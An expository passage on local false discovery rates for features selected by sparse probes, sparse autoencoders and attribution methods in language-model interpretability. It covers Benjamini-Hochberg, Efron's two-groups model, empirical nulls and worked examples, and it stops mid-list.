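# Local false discovery rates for features selected by sparse probes and attribution methods

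## Selecting a few features from thousands, and what makes a selection spurious

A local false discovery rate is the probability that one particular finding, out of many tested together, is false. Bradley Efron and other statisticians introduced it in 2001, when new laboratory methods let biologists compare thousands of genes at once. A similar problem now arises in interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Researchers search thousands of internal units for the few that represent a concept, such as positive sentiment or the French language, and some of the units they select are unrelated to that concept.

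### What the methods select from

For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in such a list. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish monosemantic neurons, which fire for a single recognisable property of the text, from polysemantic neurons, which fire for several unrelated properties. They attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions.

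Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo this packing. An encoder rewrites the activations x as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from that list. Each entry of the longer list is an SAE latent. In the version that Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, describes, training minimises the average of

‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖² + λ ‖encoder(x)‖₁

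The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute activations, and minimizing it pushes most activations to zero. The resulting dictionaries are large. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. A candidate is any neuron, SAE latent or input variable that a method could pick.

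A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "this review is positive", from a network's activations. A sparse probe uses only a small number k of the candidate features, so training it includes choosing those features. Kantamneni and colleagues rank latents by the difference between their average activations in the two classes, keep the top 16 or 128, and fit a logistic regression on them.

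The lasso chooses and fits in one step. Let y hold the labels of n texts, let X hold the candidates' activations with one column per candidate, and let β hold one coefficient per candidate. The lasso finds the β that minimises

‖y − Xβ‖² / 2n + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

*Marginal false discovery rates for penalized regression models* (Breheny, 2016) explains that the penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, and the candidates with nonzero coefficients are selected. If λ is large enough, no candidates are selected, and lowering λ lets more in. For yes/no labels, the negative log-likelihood of a logistic regression replaces the squared error.

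Attribution scores use the network's own output instead of an outside label. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines attribution for a specific edit to the activations, such as steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction, or ablation, which sets the latent to zero or to a reference value. If F is the output, H the activations and Δ(H) the edit, the attribution is the average over prompts of Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H), which is the size of the edit times the sensitivity of the output in that direction. This is a first-order estimate of the edit's average effect on the output.

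### Why a long search returns false finds

Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". An automated labelling method described one of the probe's eight top-ranked latents as mentions of living rooms and another as objects and materials related to scientific experiments. On test sentences whose language the researchers had changed, a probe using only the most relevant latent beat the probe using all eight by 0.024 in AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The science latent seems to have been selected by accident, though the automated description could also be wrong. Inspecting latents individually does not show how many accidental selections to expect.

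A p-value is the probability that a null candidate, one with no relation to the target, would produce a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. A null candidate therefore has a 1% chance of passing a 1% threshold, and about 100 of 10,000 null candidates pass. If the search also covers 50 candidates that do carry the concept, and all 50 pass, about two thirds of the 150 selected candidates are false. Correlation between candidates does not change the expected number of false selections, but it changes how far the count in a single study can stray from 100, because correlated candidates tend to pass or fail together.

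*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis returned small brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

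Searches this large are fairly new in statistics. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, recalls that in his student days simultaneous testing usually meant fewer than half a dozen hypotheses, with printed tables that might go up to 20. His own examples involve several thousand, and one SAE can have a hundred times as many candidate features. Even the number of candidates can understate the number of tests. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that when analysts let the data guide their choice of metric, cutoff or subset, the effective number of tests is much larger than the number they report. The same is true when a researcher tries several layers and several SAEs before settling on one.

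Fitting all candidates jointly does not prevent spurious selections either. In a simulation in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (2015), more than 8% of the lasso's selections were null by the time it had selected half of the true predictors.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 candidates, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false selection at or below 5%, but misses many real features. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that a few errors do little harm in a screening study if they make up a small share of the selections. If a procedure selects R candidates and V of them are null, the false discovery proportion is V/R, or zero when R is zero. The false discovery rate (FDR)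 is the expected value of that proportion over repetitions of the study.

Their procedure for keeping the FDR below a chosen level q has four steps:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m candidates.
2. Sort the p-values from the smallest, P₍₁₎, to the largest, P₍ₘ₎.
3. Find the largest i for which P₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × q.
4. Select the i candidates with the smallest p-values.

At a cutoff t, at most about m × t null candidates should pass. If i candidates pass, m × t / i is a cautious estimate of the share of them that are null. The procedure uses the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below q.

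Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments. Nine of the p-values are below 0.05, but only three meet Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/15, or 0.0033. With q = 0.05, Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure selects four, because the fourth smallest p-value, 0.0095, is below its limit of 0.0133, while the fifth, 0.0201, exceeds its limit of 0.0167, and every larger p-value also exceeds its own limit. The fourth comparison is of death rates, the result that mattered most to the trial's conclusions.

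Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the procedure keeps the FDR at or below q when the test statistics are independent. It has since become a common default, and Guo and colleagues use it to choose SAE latents within each of their tasks. However, it controls an average over studies. G'Sell, Hastie and Tibshirani (2013), in *False Variable Selection Rates in Regression*, distinguish the false discovery proportion, which describes a particular selected set, from the FDR, which describes the procedure that produced it. The two can differ greatly when candidates are correlated. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, note that the procedure may then select nothing in most studies, which counts as a proportion of zero, and in the remaining studies return lists whose share of errors is far above q.

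After selecting 129 latents at a target FDR of 0.1, Enkhbayar mistakenly suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 are false. No method can guarantee this for a single list, because if every candidate were null, even one selection would make the false proportion 100%. An FDR also doesn't show which selections on a list are more likely to be false, which is why researchers estimate a local false discovery rate for each candidate.

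### Four definitions of a spurious feature

All these quantities count null features, so they depend on what "no relation to the target" means. Suppose a researcher searches an SAE for latents that carry positive sentiment, using film reviews with positive and negative labels. Enkhbayar ran a search of this kind on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The four latents below are invented, so that the relations between them are exact:

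- The praise latent fires on approving language, and the label depends on how strongly it fires.
- The near-duplicate has the same activation as the praise latent plus a little random noise.
- The title latent fires on the names of films. Enthusiastic reviewers in this collection name the film more often, but for anyone who already knows the praise latent's activation, a title adds no information about the label.
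- The unrelated latent fires on dates, which have no connection with the label or with the other three latents.

Under the marginal definition, a candidate Xⱼ is spurious if it is independent of the label Y (Xⱼ ⊥ Y). Testing candidates one at a time uses this definition. Only the unrelated latent is spurious, since the title latent predicts the label because titles and praise occur together.

Under the fully conditional definition, a candidate Xⱼ is spurious if it is independent of Y given every other candidate. Only the praise latent is genuine under this definition, because the near-duplicate and the title latent add no information about Y once the praise latent is known. If the near-duplicate were an exact copy, each of the two would be redundant given the other, and both would be null. Candès and colleagues discuss a case of this sort, in which any small amount of noise restores a sensible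 answer. In a finite data set, though, the researcher can hardly distinguish the original from a copy with very little noise. The result also depends on how the noise enters. If both latents were noisy readings of the same underlying quantity, each would add a little information beyond the other, and neither would be null.

The pathwise definition lies between these two. Candidates enter the lasso in sequence as λ falls, and a candidate is spurious if it is independent of the label given those already in the model. Whether a candidate is spurious therefore depends on the order of entry. If the praise latent enters first, everything after it is spurious, but if the near-duplicate enters first, both count as genuine. The praise latent is still genuine in second place because it contains information that noise obscures in the near-duplicate. G'Sell and colleagues remove this dependence on order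 by judging each selected variable against the rest of the final selected set.

Under the causal definition, a latent is spurious if the network does not use it, even if it predicts the label well. Suppose the later layers use the near-duplicate, but not the other three latents, to predict whether the review will end with a recommendation. Suppose also that the two similar latents write to separate directions, so editing one does not change the other. Then the near-duplicate is the only genuine find.

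The table applies the definitions to two selections. The first contains all four latents, with the praise latent entering first. The second contains only the near-duplicate and the title latent, which enter in that order.

| | Marginal | Pathwise | Fully conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise latent | genuine | genuine | genuine | spurious |
| Near-duplicate | genuine | spurious after the praise latent | spurious | genuine |
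| Title latent | genuine | spurious after the praise latent | spurious | spurious |
| Unrelated latent | spurious | spurious | spurious | spurious |
| False share, all four selected | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| False share, near-duplicate and title latent selected | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the title latent narrowly avoids counting as false under the pathwise definition because, without the praise latent in the model, a title still provides a little information that the near-duplicate's noise obscures. For the full set, the fully conditional and causal definitions give the same false share but differ on which latents are genuine.

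The share of spurious selections depends on whether correlated variables count as spurious. Breheny simulated data with six variables that drive an outcome, 12 that are only correlated with those six, and 42 that are noise. He tuned the lasso to a marginal FDR of 10%. Noise variables made up 5% of its selections, but noise and correlated variables together made up 17%.

### Which definition to use

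Breheny defends the marginal definition on practical grounds. When two variables are strongly correlated, the data seldom show which of them matters, and methods that require this distinction miss many real effects. Finding a correlated variable can also be useful, as in genetics, where a variant close to the causal one narrows the search to a small stretch of the chromosome. *Marginal false discovery rate control for likelihood-based penalized regression models* (2017) extends this definition to models such as logistic regression, the usual form of a probe.

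Candès and colleagues accept that neighbours are useful but object to counting each one as a separate discovery. If the real discovery is a region of the chromosome, the error rate should count regions, and a rate that counts individual variants can mislead badly. The same objection applies to SAEs, where ten near-duplicates of one genuine latent would count as ten true discoveries under marginal testing and lower the share of false ones. They also note that marginal tests can miss features that matter only in combination. For example, one latent might respond to negation and another to unfavourable adjectives. "Good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. If all four occur equally often, neither latent predicts the label alone, but together they determine it.

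Breheny's argument assumes that the features cause the outcome, as genes cause disease. In a probing study, the text produces both the activations and the label, so even the fully conditional definition only describes prediction within one collection of texts. Using a different collection can change whether a selection counts as spurious. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the data contain only people's names, some of them politicians', the probe cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from one for political content in general. For the title latent, the solution would be to add hostile reviews that name the film as often as the admiring ones do.

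No such choice of data is sure to reveal what the network uses. Guo and colleagues give a minimal example in which two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts that raising it by one unit will raise the output by one unit, but the true effect is zero. They prove more generally that when an edit moves the activations in a direction they never take on natural prompts, no statistic computed from those prompts alone can determine the size or even the sign of the effect. In their tests on four language models with one SAE each, the typical attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe's coefficient. When ablating a single latent had some effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases and probes in 17–35%. The probes scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as a miss.

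*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of error as a mismatch between estimand and claim, in which researchers show that a concept is decodable from the activations but report that the network computes it. Enkhbayar's study of sentiment latents is an example. The test is fully conditional and involves no intervention on the network, but Enkhbayar presents the 129 selected latents as genuine computational features. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 383 of the 512 latents examined are noise or spurious correlations, which does not follow under any of the four definitions. An unselected latent may be unrelated to sentiment, but it may also duplicate a selected latent or carry a signal too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences.

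## Estimating the probability that one feature is null

A z-value of 3 is strong evidence in a single test, because a null candidate reaches it only about once in 740 tries. In a search over thousands of candidates, the strength of that evidence depends on how many candidates are null and how often real features produce similar values. The researcher knows neither in advance, but Efron, Storey and Tibshirani (2001), in *Microarrays Empirical Bayes Methods, and False Discovery Rates*, proposed using the data from a large search to learn about both. Their approach is called empirical Bayes because it estimates prior probabilities from the data instead of taking them from an analyst's beliefs.

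### The two-groups model

Efron's two-groups model assumes that each candidate is null with probability π₀ and real with probability 1 − π₀. The z-values of null candidates have density f₀, usually the standard normal N(0,1), and those of real candidates have density f₁. A density describes how common values near each point are. All the z-values together have the density

f(z) = π₀ f₀(z) + (1 − π₀) f₁(z)

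Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a candidate is null once its z-value is known. It multiplies the prior probability of being null by the density of z for null candidates, and divides by the density of z for all candidates:

fdr(z) = π₀ f₀(z) / f(z)

This is the local false discovery rate, which can also be understood in terms of counts. Among N candidates, about N f(z) d have z-values in a narrow interval of width d around z, and about N π₀ f₀(z) d of those are null. The local fdr is the second number divided by the first.

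Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 SAE latents for a link with positive sentiment, and 95% of the latents are null, with z-values from N(0,1), while 5% are real, with z-values from N(3,1). At z = 3, the null part of the density is 0.95 × 0.00443 = 0.0042, and the real part is 0.05 × 0.399 = 0.0199. The local fdr is 0.0042 / (0.0042 + 0.0199), or about 17%.

If the researcher selects every latent with a z-value of 3 or more, they get about 13 of the 9,500 null latents and 250 of the 500 real ones. Of these 263 latents, 4.9% are null, but a latent exactly at the cutoff has a 17% chance of being null. The average is lower because many of the 263 have much larger z-values and are almost certainly real.

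| z | Local fdr at z | Latents at z or above | Null latents among them | Share null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 81% | 637 | 216 | 34% |
| 2.5 | 49% | 405 | 59 | 15% |
| 3.0 | 17% | 263 | 13 | 4.9% |
| 3.5 | 4.5% | 156 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 4.0 | 1.0% | 80 | 0.3 | 0.4% |

### From single features to a selected set

The two kinds of rate in the table are linked by an exact identity: the probability that a selected candidate is null equals the average local fdr over the selected region. To prove it, let A be any region of z-values, such as all values of 3 or more. By Bayes' rule,

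Pr(null | z in A) = ∫ₐ π₀ f₀(z) dz / ∫ₐ f(z) dz

where both integrals run over A. The definition of the local fdr implies that π₀ f₀(z) = fdr(z) f(z), so

Pr(null | z in A) = ∫ₐ fdr(z) f(z) dz / ∫ₐ f(z) dz

The right-hand side is the average of fdr(z) over the candidates that fall in A. If the candidates are independent, this average is also the expected false discovery proportion, given that A contains at least one candidate. The FDR is slightly lower because it includes empty selections as zeros, but the difference is usually negligible in a large search.

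Given the z-values, the expected number of null features on a list is the sum of the local fdrs of all the features on it. A list of five latents with local fdrs of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.17 has an expected 0.4 null features, or 8% of the list. This holds even if the researcher chooses the cutoff after seeing the z-values, because the local fdrs already take those values into account. The sum can be wrong if the researcher also used other information to select the latents, such as whether their descriptions sounded right.

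Many studies report a q-value for each candidate. The q-value, which John Storey introduced, is the smallest FDR level at which the procedure would select that candidate. It therefore describes all candidates at least as extreme as that one, while the local fdr describes only candidates with the same z-value. In the example, a latent at z = 3 has a q-value of about 5% and a local fdr of 17%.

### Fitting a smooth curve to the z-values

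The formula for the local fdr contains f but not f₁, so researchers don't need to know the distribution of z-values for real features. They can estimate f from all the observed z-values. They also need f₀. The theoretical choice is N(0,1), but correlation between candidates can make that choice wrong.

Efron demonstrates the method on measurements of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without. For each gene, he compares the two groups with a t-test and converts the t-statistic to a z-value with the same tail probability. The same conversion would work for a latent's activations on positive and negative reviews.

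Seventeen genes have z-values between 3.1 and 3.3. If 93% of all the genes are null, about 2.68 null genes should fall in that interval, so a rough estimate of the local fdr there is 2.68/17, or 0.16. A count as small as 17 is noisy, however. Lindsey's method, which Efron's program locfdr uses, reduces the noise by fitting one smooth curve to all the counts:

1. Divide the z-values into narrow bins and count how many fall in each. Efron uses 49 bins of width 0.2.
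2. Treat each count as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of events. Its mean is N × (bin width) × f(x), where x is the middle of the bin.
3. Fit a Poisson regression in which the logarithm of the mean is a polynomial in x. Efron uses degree seven. A polynomial of degree two would force f to be a normal curve, and the extra terms let its tails take other shapes.
4. Divide π₀ f₀(z) by the fitted f(z).

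The smoothed estimate for the interval from 3.1 to 3.3 is 0.24. Across the whole study, 51 genes have a local fdr of at most 0.2, 26 with positive z-values and 25 with negative ones. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure with q = 0.1 selects 60 genes.

*Size, Power and False Discovery Rates* (Efron, 2007) estimates an FDR of 0.105 for the 25 genes with negative z-values as a group, but their local fdrs range from 0.01 at z = −4.4 to 0.20 at the cutoff of −3.39. A researcher who can follow up only a few genes could use the local fdrs to decide where to start.

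Efron admits that his cutoff of 0.2 is subjective, but he chose it because much higher values risk wasting investigators' resources. At 0.2, a gene is four times as likely to be real as null. If at least 90% of genes are null, the odds that a gene is real are at most 1 to 9 before seeing the data, so the data must be at least 36 times as likely under "real" as under "null". He notes that tests of a single hypothesis usually require a factor of about 3.

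If 7% of the genes are real, there are about 422 real genes, and the list of 51 misses most of them. Most real genes have z-values in ranges where null genes outnumber them, and only 11% have a local fdr below 0.2. Efron expects a repeat of the study to produce a list of about 50 genes that barely overlaps with the original. Similarly, two sparse probes trained on different text samples could select very different latents even if few of their selections were null.

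### Estimating the density without bins

Strimmer (2008), in *A unified approach to false discovery rate estimation*, finds that Poisson regression works extremely well in general but can have trouble when the density has a sharp peak. The method also requires choosing the bin width and the flexibility of the curve, and it can assign a higher local fdr to a candidate with stronger evidence than to one with weaker evidence.

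Strimmer's program fdrtool uses an estimator by Ulf Grenander that avoids these problems. It works with p-values and assumes only that their density, f(p), never rises as p increases. Null p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 and the local fdr simplifies to π₀/f(p).

We can estimate f(p) from a plot of the share of p-values at or below each value of p. The plot is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1. A string stretched tightly over the top of the staircase would form straight pieces, each less steep than the one before. The estimate of f(p) is the slope of the string at p.

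For example, suppose 40 of 1,000 p-values are at or below 0.002, 60 are at or below 0.01, and the string runs straight between those two points. Its slope there is (0.060 − 0.040) / (0.010 − 0.002) = 2.5. With π₀ = 1, the local fdr of the 20 candidates between the points is 1/2.5, or 40%. A direct count gives the same result, since 1,000 null candidates would have about eight p-values in that interval, or 40% of the 20 observed. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure instead uses the line from the origin to the point at 0.01. That line has a slope of 6, which gives an FDR estimate of 17% for all 60 candidates.

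When π₀ is below 1, the string's slope can fall below π₀, the lowest value the model allows for f(p). Strimmer adjusts the staircase to respect this limit, which also keeps every local fdr at or below 1.

### Using effect sizes, and errors of sign

A z-value combines the size of an effect with the precision of its measurement. Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, keeps the two separate with his program ashr, which takes an estimated effect bⱼ and a standard error sⱼ for each candidate. For a latent, the effect could be the difference between its average activations on positive and negative reviews.

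Ashr assumes that true effects are either exactly zero, with probability π₀, or come from a mixture of normal distributions centred on zero. The standard deviations σ₁ to σ_K of these distributions form a fixed grid from very small to very large, and the program estimates their weights w₁ to w_K. Measurement error adds sⱼ² to the variance, so the density of an estimated effect is

π₀ N(bⱼ; 0, sⱼ²) + Σₖ wₖ N(bⱼ; 0, σₖ² + sⱼ²)

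where N(b; 0, v) is the density at b of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. The program finds the weights that fit all the estimates best, with a penalty that favours a large π₀. It then applies Bayes' rule to each candidate. The local fdr is the π₀ term divided by the whole expression.

This model assumes that large effects are rarer than small ones. Stephens considers this assumption natural because wherever an effect of exactly zero is plausible, one very close to zero should be too. The 10,000-latent example violates the assumption, since every real effect in it has the same large size. When Stephens simulated effects from a distribution with two separate peaks, ashr slightly underestimated π₀, which makes local fdrs too low.

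Keeping precision separate helps when some measurements are much noisier than others. In another simulation, Stephens gave half the candidates a standard error of 1 and the other half a standard error of 10. Adding the noisy half raised the error rates that locfdr and the q-value method estimated for the precise half, but it left ashr's estimates unchanged. Latents that fire on only a few of the sampled texts could cause the same problem in a probing study. The advantage also depends on assuming that an effect's size is unrelated to its standard error. Ashr can relax that assumption, but then it loses some or all of the advantage.

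Stephens also proposes the local false sign rate, the probability of getting an effect's direction wrong when forced to call it positive or negative. Suppose an effect has a 95% chance of being negative, a 3% chance of being zero and a 2% chance of being positive. Its local fdr is 3%, but its local false sign rate is 5%, because calling it negative would be wrong if it were zero or positive.

The false sign rate is never lower than the local fdr, and it depends less on π₀. At z = 0, the local fdr can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how many effects are exactly zero. If positive and negative effects are equally common, the false sign rate there is at least one half whatever π₀ is, because z = 0 is not evidence for either sign. For a probe, the sign shows whether a latent's activity makes the label more or less likely.

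### How many candidates are null

The usual way to estimate π₀ is to look where real features are rare. Few real features have large p-values, so nearly all the candidates with p-values above some λ, such as 0.5, should be null. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, use a version of Storey's estimator for m candidates:

π̂₀ = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) m)

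In the 10,000-latent example, a one-sided p-value above 0.5 means a negative z-value. About 4,750 null latents and, on average, fewer than one real latent have negative z-values, so the estimate is 0.95, which is correct. If the real latents' z-values came from N(1,1) instead, about 79 of them would also be negative, and the estimate would rise to 0.966. Weak real features look like null ones, so the estimate tends to be too high, which makes local fdrs too high as well.

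The simplest choice is to set π₀ = 1, as Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure does. Since the true π₀ can't exceed 1, this can only raise the local fdr. The increase is small when nearly all candidates are null. At z = 3 in the example, the estimate rises from 17.4% to 18.3%. If only half the candidates were null, setting π₀ = 1 would double every local fdr.

More data will not fully solve the problem, because an effect of zero is indistinguishable from a sufficiently small one. Stephens points out that the data can put an upper limit on π₀ but not a lower one, since every candidate might have a tiny effect. In *Interpretation of local false discovery rates under the zero assumption*, Xiang, Ignatiadis and McCullagh (2024) simulated 10,000 observations in which no effect was exactly zero, so the true probability of a null was zero for every candidate. The common packages locfdr, fdrtool and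 q-value all returned local fdrs far from zero.

They prove that these programs instead estimate the probability that an effect is negligible, where the definition of negligible becomes stricter as |z| grows. For one family of distributions in which large effects are rare, an effect is negligible if it is smaller than about 1.38/|z| standard errors, or 0.46 standard errors at z = 3. This interpretation may suit neural networks better than the original one, because a latent's activation is unlikely to have exactly no association with a label, and researchers mostly want to exclude latents whose association is too small to matter.

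For some statistics, a null candidate is as likely to score −w as w, so the local fdr can be estimated without knowing π₀ or f₀. The number of candidates that score near −w is roughly the number of null candidates to expect near w. Xiang, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null*, therefore estimate the ratio f(−w)/f(w). This ratio is never lower than the true local fdr, because any real features with negative scores only increase the numerator.

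### A probability for something that is already true or false

The two-groups model treats whether each candidate is null as random. But a latent either is related to a label or is not, so a statistician who rejects prior probabilities for such facts could object that "a 17% chance of being null" has no meaning.

Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, answer with a definition that needs no prior. They fix which candidates are null and let fᵢ be the density of candidate i's test statistic over repetitions of the study. Then

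fdr(t) = Σ fᵢ(t) over null candidates / Σ fᵢ(t) over all candidates

If all null candidates share the density f₀, this becomes π₀ f₀(t) / f(t), where π₀ is now the actual share of null candidates and f is the average of all the candidates' densities. The formula has the same form as Efron's, so his estimators apply.

In this definition, the candidate that produces the value t is random. If some candidate's statistic equals t, the probability that it is candidate i is proportional to fᵢ(t), so the probability that it is null is the ratio above. In the 10,000-latent example, whether a particular latent is null doesn't change between repetitions of the study, but across many repetitions, 17% of the latents with z = 3 are null.

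The local fdr is therefore calibrated. Xiang and colleagues prove that if a candidate's local fdr equals α, the probability that it is null is α, again treating the identity of the candidate as random. The theorem is about the true local fdr, and an estimate comes close to it only when there are many candidates, the dependence between them is mild and the estimate of f is good.

A feature's local fdr therefore depends on the set of candidates tested as well as on its own score. If the researcher in the example had tested only 1,000 latents and half of them were real, a latent at z = 3 would have a local fdr of 1.1% instead of 17%. *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing and False-Discovery Rates*, a textbook chapter, discusses whether it makes sense for the conclusion about one gene to depend on the results for the others. This dependence makes sense if the other candidates are a fair guide to how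 often candidates of this kind are real. Xiang and colleagues suggest using a smaller comparison group when an analyst has reason to think that some hypotheses are more likely to be true than others.

Another option is to adjust the local fdr of a candidate that looked promising beforehand. In Efron's example, a gene has a local fdr of 0.40 in a study where 90% of genes are null. If earlier knowledge puts that gene's chance of being null at 50% instead of 90%, its local fdr falls to 0.069. *Covariate-localized False Discovery Rates* (2026) models such differences by letting π₀ and the distribution of real effects vary with known properties of each candidate.

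### Why q-values mislead about single features

Xiang and colleagues tested calibration by simulating 3,000 independent z-values, of which 150 came from N(2,1) and the rest from N(0,1). They repeated this 10,000 times. Each time, they calculated a q-value for every candidate and estimated its local fdr with a slightly modified version of Strimmer's method. They then grouped candidates with similar values and counted how many in each group were null.

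About half of the candidates with a q-value near 25% were null, compared with close to a quarter of those with an estimated local fdr near 25%. The q-values were not wrong as estimates of the FDR, but anyone who read one as the probability that a single candidate was null would have been far too confident in that candidate. The simulation favours the local fdr estimator because the candidates are independent and the null distribution is known exactly.

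The gap also appears in real data. The same researchers reanalysed published experiments on "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that are meant to influence behaviour. Of 261 statistically significant results, 202 passed a version of Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure with a target FDR of 10%. By their estimate, 0.6% of the half with the smallest p-values were null, compared with 22% of the other half and about 32% of the results nearest the cutoff.

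### Limiting the error of the weakest selection

Soloff and colleagues argue that a researcher should judge each selection by what it adds. If one false lead does as much harm as four real features do good, a candidate is worth selecting only when its local fdr is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. An FDR of 0.2 would be a poor target for the same researcher, because the harm from the false leads would cancel out the benefit of the real features.

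In one of their simulations, with 64 tests and three quarters of the candidates null, Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure at q = 0.2 kept the FDR at or below 0.2, but the weakest candidate it selected was probably null.

They propose the support line procedure, which targets the weakest selection directly. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and choose a level ℓ. For each k, calculate the surplus

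ℓk/m − P₍ₖ₎

and select the k candidates with the smallest p-values, where k is the number that makes the surplus largest. If no surplus is positive, select nothing. With q = ℓ, Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure goes on to the last k at which the surplus is not negative, so it keeps adding candidates after they have started to reduce the surplus.

If the p-values are independent and null ones are uniform, the probability that the last selection is null is exactly π₀ℓ for any ℓ up to 1. The proof moves one null p-value from 0 to 1 while the others stay fixed. The largest surplus shrinks only while this p-value is the last one selected, and it then shrinks by as much as the p-value grows. It shrinks by ℓ/m in total, because the list ends up one selection shorter. This p-value is therefore the last one selected over a set of values with total length ℓ/m, and a uniform p-value falls in that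 set with probability ℓ/m. Summing over the π₀m null candidates gives π₀ℓ.

The proof needs no prior, because it holds even when whether each candidate is null is fixed. If smaller p-values mean lower local fdrs, the last candidate selected has the highest local fdr of those selected. The procedure is then equivalent to selecting every candidate whose local fdr, estimated by Grenander's method with π₀ = 1, is at most ℓ.

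In the 10,000-latent example, the support line procedure with ℓ = 0.2 would select about 271 latents, 14 of them null, and the weakest would have a 19% chance of being null. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure with q = 0.1 would select about 340, 32 of them null, and the weakest would have a 34% chance of being null. About a quarter of the 69 extra latents that Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure selects are null.

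These figures assume independent latents. When Soloff and colleagues simulated correlated tests, the weakest selection was null more often than π₀ℓ, and the excess grew with the correlation. The excess was larger when the procedure estimated π₀ from the data than when it used the cautious value of 1.

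## Choosing the null distribution when candidates are correlated or unlike

The local fdrs in the 10,000-latent example depend on null z-values following N(0,1). If the null z-values instead had a standard deviation of 1.5, while those of the real latents still followed N(3,1), a null latent would reach z = 3 as often as it reached z = 2 before. About 216 of the 9,500 null latents would then pass the z = 3 cutoff, up from 13. They would make up 46% of the 466 selected latents, and a latent at exactly z = 3 would have a 63% chance of being null, up from 17%.

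A researcher who still used N(0,1) for f₀ would report a local fdr of 8% at z = 3, down from the original 17%. The reported value falls because the extra null latents raise f, which is estimated from the observed z-values, while π₀f₀ stays the same.

### Three null distributions

The theoretical null is the distribution derived mathematically for a single test, usually N(0,1). A researcher builds a permutation null by repeatedly shuffling the labels among the texts and recomputing every z-value. The empirical null is a normal distribution fitted to the centre of the observed z-values, where nearly all candidates should be null. Two other methods, knockoffs and networks with random weights, create artificial candidates instead of shuffling labels.

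Efron's *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004) compares the three nulls on a study of 1,391 people with HIV. The study tests whether each of six drugs causes mutations at each of 74 sites in the virus's genome, which gives 444 z-values. The centre of their histogram resembles a normal distribution with mean −0.35 and standard deviation 1.20. In the bin around z = −3, the smoothed histogram has 6.37 z-values. The expected count there is 0.62 under the theoretical null and 3.90 under the empirical null, so with π₀ set to 1 the local fdr is 0.10 or 0.61, respectively. Across the study, 53 drug–site pairs have a local fdr below 0.1 with the theoretical null, and 35 with the empirical null.

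Shuffling did not explain the difference, because the permutation null had a standard deviation of 0.965, slightly narrower than the theoretical one. Permutation corrects for test statistics that are not quite normal, as when a latent's activations are very skewed. But it also removes every other difference between the groups, including unmeasured ones such as the patients' ages or earlier treatments.

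Efron shows the effect of such unmeasured differences with a model in which each of many tests compares n treated subjects with n controls. Adding a random difference between the groups, with variance 2/n, to each test widens the spread of the t-statistics by a factor of √2 but hardly changes the permutation null. He argues that the right null depends on whether these added differences would keep the same values if someone repeated the study. If they would, they are real effects and the permutation null is reasonable. If they would take new values, and perhaps new signs, they are noise, and only the empirical null allows for them.

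For a probe, the choice of null depends on which texts the claim is about. Suppose the positive reviews in one collection happen to be longer than the negative ones, and many latents respond weakly to length. These latents' associations with the label would recur in a new sample from the same collection, but could vanish or reverse in reviews from another website. The empirical null is therefore the better choice for a claim about sentiment in general.

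Unmeasured differences spread out the real candidates too. If both groups of latents in the example had a standard deviation of 1.5, a latent would need a z-value of about 4.75, up from 2.94, to reach a local fdr of 0.2. About 61 of the 500 real latents would pass, down from 261.

### Fitting the null to the central z-values

The fit uses the fact that the logarithm of a normal density is a parabola:

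log f₀(z) = constant − (z − δ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

Here δ₀ is the centre of the null and σ₀ is its standard deviation. Near the centre f is almost equal to π₀f₀, and π₀ only changes the constant, so the curvature of log f gives σ₀ even if π₀ is unknown. Efron's procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve f to the histogram of z-values by Poisson regression.
2. Find the point where f is highest, which is the estimate of δ₀.
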